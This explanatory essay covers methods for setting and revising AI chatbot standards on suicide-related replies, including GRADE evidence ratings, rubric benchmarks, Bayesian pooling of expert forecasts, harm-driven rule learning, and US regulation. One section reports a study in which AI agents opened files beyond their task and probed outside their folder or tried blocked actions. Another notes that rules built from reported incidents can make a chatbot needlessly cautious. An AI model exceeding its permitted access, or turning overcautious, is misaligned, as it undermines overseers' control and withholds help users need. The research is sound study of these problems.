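Ethicists can't settle the matter as a pharmacologist can settle a question about a dose, because no later event shows that an ethicist was right. They can point out what the trial failed to measure, ask whether someone who approves of this lie would also accept one from their doctor, and give reasons that other people can examine. Popularity is a poor test of their advice, since many people might prefer the comforting lie. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred an AI's advice on ethical dilemmas to a human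 expert's about 60 percent of the time, but that preference doesn't show that the AI's advice was better. Ethical review can also fail. The Zurich committee recognised before the experiment began that it would be difficult to justify, which no measure of persuasion could have revealed, but approved it anyway.

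## Ways to combine expert drafts with measured outcomes

A developer needs a standard for its AI's replies now, but the outcomes that would show which replies are better may take years to collect. Until then, the developer can use a standard drafted by experts, provided it decides in advance how evidence will change the draft. Medicine, forensic psychology, statistics and AI research each have a method for doing this, and the methods tend to fail in different ways.

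### Marking each rule with its evidence

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel names a kind of patient, two options and an outcome, gathers the relevant studies, and rates its certainty about the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another or are too small, or if some results seem to have gone unpublished. It also lowers the rating for indirectness, meaning that the studies involved people, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in question. It can raise the rating for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

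The rating then limits how firmly the panel may word its finding. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical research, checks for wording that matches the rating: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

A panel could apply GRADE to reply A (the crisis number) and reply B (the direct question). One relevant study is a trial by Gould and colleagues (2005), who randomly assigned 2,342 American high school students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. The questions did not make students more distressed. This evidence starts at high, but a school survey is very different from a late-night conversation with a chatbot, so the panel might lower it by two levels. It could end up with ratings like these:

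| Claim behind the rule | Evidence | Rating | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about suicide does not increase distress | A randomised trial of a school survey | Low | Asking may make little or no difference to distress |
| Asking directly leads to fewer crises | Clinicians' experience | Very low | It is very uncertain whether asking prevents crises |
| Giving the number first leads to fewer crises | Clinicians' experience | Very low | It is very uncertain whether this prevents crises |

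GRADE panels decide how strongly to recommend something separately from how certain the evidence is. A rule against telling a suicidal user how many tablets are lethal can be strong without any trial, because breaking it could kill someone and following it has few downsides. A rule about whether to send reply A or reply B would be weak until there was better evidence. A developer can therefore use the ratings to see which rules most need testing.

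The weakness of this arrangement is that people can ignore the ratings. Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that more than half of the World Health Organization's strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Ratings are easier to ignore in chatbot training, because a five-point criterion influences the model equally whether a large trial or a guess supports it. A developer could give fewer points to criteria with low ratings, except those that guard against severe harm.

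### What supports HealthBench's criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of physician-written rubrics, has no such ratings. According to *GAPS* (2025), people wrote and weighted each point without a clear reason for ranking one above another, and nothing formally connects the rubrics to the medical evidence. The paper presents a competing test that generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines and uses GRADE.

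Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) doubt that HealthBench drew on the right experts for conversations about mental health. In *Mindbench.ai*, they point out that only a few HealthBench cases concern mental health and that clinicians from other fields scored most of those. They too were introducing an alternative, a platform for evaluating chatbots in mental health.

*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) offers the best reply to the complaint about evidence. It checked the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, the later test for clinicians' own tasks. After setting aside 150 non-clinical criteria, the researchers found a supporting passage in an authoritative guideline for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89 percent. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and did not mention 67. For the other nine, the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most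 of the matching, and the researchers lowered their claim to 86 percent to allow for its errors.

So most of these criteria have support beyond the judgment of the physicians who wrote them. But guidelines can rest on weak evidence, which is why GRADE exists. The 150 criteria that the researchers set aside also include those about seeking context, such as asking the user for missing information. Much of the difference between replies A and B is whether they ask what the user means, so the check provides little evidence for choosing between them.

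### A fixed list and a human verdict

Psychologists who assess whether a prisoner or patient will become violent often use structured professional judgment. The best-known tool, the HCR-20, lists 20 factors that earlier research has linked to violence. Ten concern the person's history, five their current state and five their future circumstances, such as whether they will have support. The assessor marks each factor as absent, partly present or present, considers how much it matters in this case, and then rates the overall risk as low, moderate or high without using a formula.

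Research on outcomes helps to choose the factors and a person combines them, which is nearly the reverse of the division of labour that Dawes recommended.

Comparisons of structured judgment with purely statistical tools have had mixed results. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) combined studies of 45,398 sexual offenders. People who committed another sexual offence scored higher than those who did not, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations with statistical tools, 0.46 with structured judgment and 0.42 with unaided judgment. These differences correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.68, 0.63 and 0.62, so structure added little to unaided judgment, although only a handful of studies had tested it. For violence in general, Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) found that nine tools of both kinds predicted about equally well. In a study of 100 forensic patients, Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) found that assessors'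 final ratings improved prediction beyond the sum of the HCR-20 factors.

Supporters of structured judgment add that its purpose is to prevent violence. If an assessor rates someone as high risk and the person then gets help that prevents violence, the rating will look wrong. That is fair, but it applies equally to a statistical score that someone acts on.

A company could review its chatbot's conversations in the same way. A clinician would answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide and whether it offered human help, then give an overall verdict with a reason. One advantage is that the clinician can object to how the chatbot achieved a result. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by listening and the other by making threats. A chatbot might get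 users to ring a crisis line by frightening them, and a count of calls would not reveal that.

The overall verdict could bring back the inconsistency that the list removed. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found only a few studies in which assessors could adjust a statistical score, and in those the adjusted scores predicted less accurately than the original ones. The company should therefore record both the clinician's verdict and a simple sum of the answers, and check later which was closer to what happened to users.

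### Revising an expert forecast with a trial

A developer can also treat the experts' view as a first estimate and revise it using outcome data. For this to work, the experts have to forecast an effect, and the points in a rubric are not forecasts.

Suppose the experts expect reply A to cut crises by 2 percentage points compared with reply B, give or take 1. A trial then finds a cut of 0.5 points, give or take 0.5. Here "give or take" means one standard deviation of uncertainty. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, each estimate gets a weight that depends on how precise it is:

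weight = 1 ÷ (give or take)²

The experts' weight is 1 and the trial's is 4, so:

combined estimate = (2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8

If the experts disagree widely, so that their forecast is 2 points, give or take 3, the weight on their forecast drops to 0.11 and the combined estimate is 0.54. The table also includes a case in which the experts are extremely confident.

| Experts' forecast | Combined with the trial | Chance that reply A does not reduce crises |
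|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, give or take 0.5 | 16% |
| 2, give or take 3 | 0.54, give or take 0.49 | 14% |
| 2, give or take 1 | 0.8, give or take 0.45 | 4% |
| 2, give or take 0.2 | 1.79, give or take 0.19 | Under 0.1% |

These differences can change the standard. If the company had decided that reply A must cut crises by at least 0.6 points to justify putting off some users, it would adopt the reply only in the last two cases. A larger trial would reduce the experts' influence. With four times as many people, the trial's uncertainty would halve, and if the measured reduction were still 0.5 points, the estimate based on the moderately confident experts would fall from 0.8 to 0.59.

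The method fails when experts are overconfident. In the last row, their estimate almost overrides the trial result, although nothing in the arithmetic shows that their confidence is justified. The company can catch some such cases by checking whether the two estimates are compatible before combining them. Here the estimates, 2 and 0.5, differ by 1.5 points. If the experts' uncertainty is 1 point, a gap that large would often occur by chance. If it is 0.2 points, such a gap would occur by chance only about once in 200 trials, which suggests that the experts were overconfident or that something went wrong with the trial.

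A company could estimate the experts' uncertainty from how much they disagree. Dwyer and colleagues chose a format for their platform that preserves this information. In one item from an established test of crisis responses, a client has thoughts too terrible to tell anybody. Experts' scores varied little for a reply that reflected the client's fear back (a standard deviation of 0.38) and much more for one that offered professional reassurance (1.07). But these scores measure appropriateness, so they would not supply the forecast. Experts who share a mistake, as the advocates of debriefing did, would also seem too certain. A safer approach is to widen the uncertainty according to the size of the errors in such experts' past forecasts.

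The formula gives bad data as much weight as good data. In the invented log of 10,000 conversations, crises were 5.2 points more common after reply A because the model gave it mostly to people in danger. The usual calculation puts the uncertainty in that figure at only about 0.5 points. Combining it with the experts' forecast of 2 points, give or take 1, would suggest that reply A raises crises by more than 3 points, when in that example it lowers them by 0.7.

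### Rules written from recorded harm

Another option is to start with a minimal standard and add a rule whenever something goes wrong. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, automated this for AI agents with a method called EPO-Safe. The experiments used five small puzzles in which the score the agent can see leaves out something the designer cares about. In one, the agent's shortest route to its goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. That route has a visible score of 45 but a true score of 35, while a short detour scores 43 on both.

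The agent, a language model, starts with the instruction to reach the target efficiently. It makes three attempts and learns its visible score and which steps were dangerous, but not why. It then rewrites its instructions and repeats the process for three rounds. After one round of the box puzzle, it had written that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". This rule is correct, and a person can read and check it.

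With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the median run ended with no danger warnings in each of the five puzzles, but it did not always find the best route. In a puzzle where a supervisor is present only half the time, the median run had a true score of 25, against 41 for the safe route. Agents also learned to avoid every warning in five written scenarios, such as one about moving a database. Agents that saw only the visible score did worse, and in a boat-racing puzzle they could abandon a safe course they had started with. Reflecting on experience therefore did not help without a separate signal of harm.

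Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, true scores fell by 15 percent on average, but by 59 percent in the supervisor puzzle. Some agents coped by treating an action as dangerous only after it had triggered warnings in at least two attempts. This rule is sensible in a puzzle, but if a chatbot used it, a second person could be harmed before the chatbot treated the action as dangerous.

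Gallego did not test missed or late warnings, and expects missed ones to cause more trouble than false ones. Missed and late warnings are the usual problems with chatbots, because a company rarely hears of a crisis and hears late when it does. The company could have clinicians flag dangerous replies immediately, and Gallego argues that people can often recognise danger without being able to explain it, much as OpenAI's testers sensed that the GPT-4o update was off. But a clinician's flag is an expert opinion about a reply, so rules learned from such flags would depend on the same forecasts as a rubric, even though they would seem to come from experience.

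Rules written in response to harm also cover only failures that have already happened, as Gallego acknowledges. They can make a chatbot too cautious. If a user dies after a long talk with a chatbot that never mentioned a crisis line, there may be an investigation and a new rule in favour of reply A, but nobody files a report when a user reads the number, feels dismissed and closes the window. The agents in the puzzles avoided this problem because their visible score penalised needless detours.

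### Counting the uneventful cases

A list of incidents also leaves out the cases where the same behaviour did no harm. If the chatbot gave the crisis number in twenty harmful conversations, that count means little without knowing how often it gave the number and no harm followed. Jiang and Colditz (2026) address this in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* by following whole groups of AI agents, as epidemiologists follow smokers and non-smokers.

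In the study, 200 agents built on nine language models each worked through the same 18 tasks. The researchers told every agent which files it needed and counted it as curious if it opened others in its folder. They also recorded probing, which included searching outside the folder or trying something that the system blocks. Agents were curious in 23 percent of tasks and probed in 18 percent. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing (interval 5 to 38 percent).

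A second group of 106 agents analysed data in 20 tasks each, and 30 percent of their answers were wrong or missing. Agents that had more often checked their data in earlier tasks made fewer mistakes in the next one. If checking was the cause, about 7 percent of the errors (interval 0 to 14 percent) would have been avoided if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did.

A developer could turn these results into rules, such as limiting which files an agent can open. Jiang and Colditz warn that something they did not measure could explain the associations. An agent that gets stuck, for example, might open extra files and then search elsewhere, in which case blocking the files would not stop the search. They also say the figures do not show how agents behave in real use.

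### What simulation can replace

With simulated tasks, a developer can settle such doubts fairly easily. It can block the extra files for a random half of the agents and see whether they probe less. To detect a drop of a quarter in probing, it would need about 1,000 tasks per group if the tasks were independent, and more in practice because each agent does several. The developer can also reset a task and try both options from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real user. It sees every result immediately and needs no one's consent because the agents work on invented files.

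Simulation works here because deleting a file in a test system removes it much as it would in a real one, so a rule against careless deletion has a good chance of carrying over. For reply A and reply B, the developer needs to observe how a distressed person reacts, but a simulated user's reaction is only a language model's guess. Simulated conversations can show whether a chatbot follows a rule about crisis numbers, but a company still needs real people, and their consent, to find out whether the rule helps.

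### California's law on companion chatbots

Legislators also have to combine the two sources, usually before much evidence exists. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company that runs one must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

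The law therefore makes the crisis number part of the standard without first requiring outcome data. A company can still have the chatbot ask directly, as long as the referral also appears. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not specify whether "I don't see the point of any of this any more" counts as expressing them.

From July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued, without any personal information about users. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, more users may have been suicidal, or the company may have made its detection system more sensitive. The figures count only the referrals chatbots made, so they cannot show whether anyone rang the crisis line or was safer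 for it. People injured by a violation can sue, but a court would then ask whether the company followed the law, and a company can follow it fully even if the required referrals do no good.

### The FDA and generative mental health devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to requiring measured outcomes, but for fewer products. It regulates software only if the software meets the definition of a medical device. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, they considered products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The FDA's rules may therefore not cover a general chatbot, though they would cover one that its maker sells as a treatment for depression.

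Law360 reported that FDA advisers considered a therapy chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. They wanted studies of the risk of suicide and other harm, and evidence from a controlled study that the chatbot reduces symptoms. One adviser also wanted the FDA to watch for isolation and AI-triggered psychosis after approval. Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, an article on a mental health app's website, that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by late September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

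In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper suggests assessing a device partly as regulators assess doctors, by testing its competence and then confirming it in practice. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), makers would fix the scoring rubrics, expert judges and pass marks before testing. They would then confirm the results under real or realistic conditions, which might mean having clinicians review real cases or running a forward-looking study. This would not always require a trial. The FDA paper also recognises that a device may delay help if it directs people to care too rarely, and may cause anxiety and lose their trust if it does so too often. A rubric that only rewards giving the crisis number would not catch a device that directs people to care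 too often.

The FDA is also considering whether closer monitoring after launch could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. The law firm WSGR lists three forms of monitoring in the paper: repeating the tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and checking for declining performance as conditions change. None of these requires finding out what happened to patients. Such evidence is already rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study in which only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had been evaluated for patient outcomes.

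All this may change, because the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Under a separate FDA pilot, the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected makers can offer devices for certain conditions, including depression and anxiety, before the FDA has authorised them for that use. In return, the makers collect data on how patients fare, which the FDA expects them to use when they apply for authorisation. The devices must support treatment that a clinician supervises and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The pilot works alongside a Medicare programme that pays according to whether patients reach defined health goals. The pilot's first participant was Dexcom, which makes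 glucose monitors (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

The pilot carries some of the risks of learning from outcomes. The FDA says it might not enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, although these are the main protections for people whose results become data. It suggests that makers submit performance goals and a plan for analysing the results, but its description of the pilot does not mention a comparison group. Without one, a chatbot could meet its goals simply because many people with depression improve anyway.
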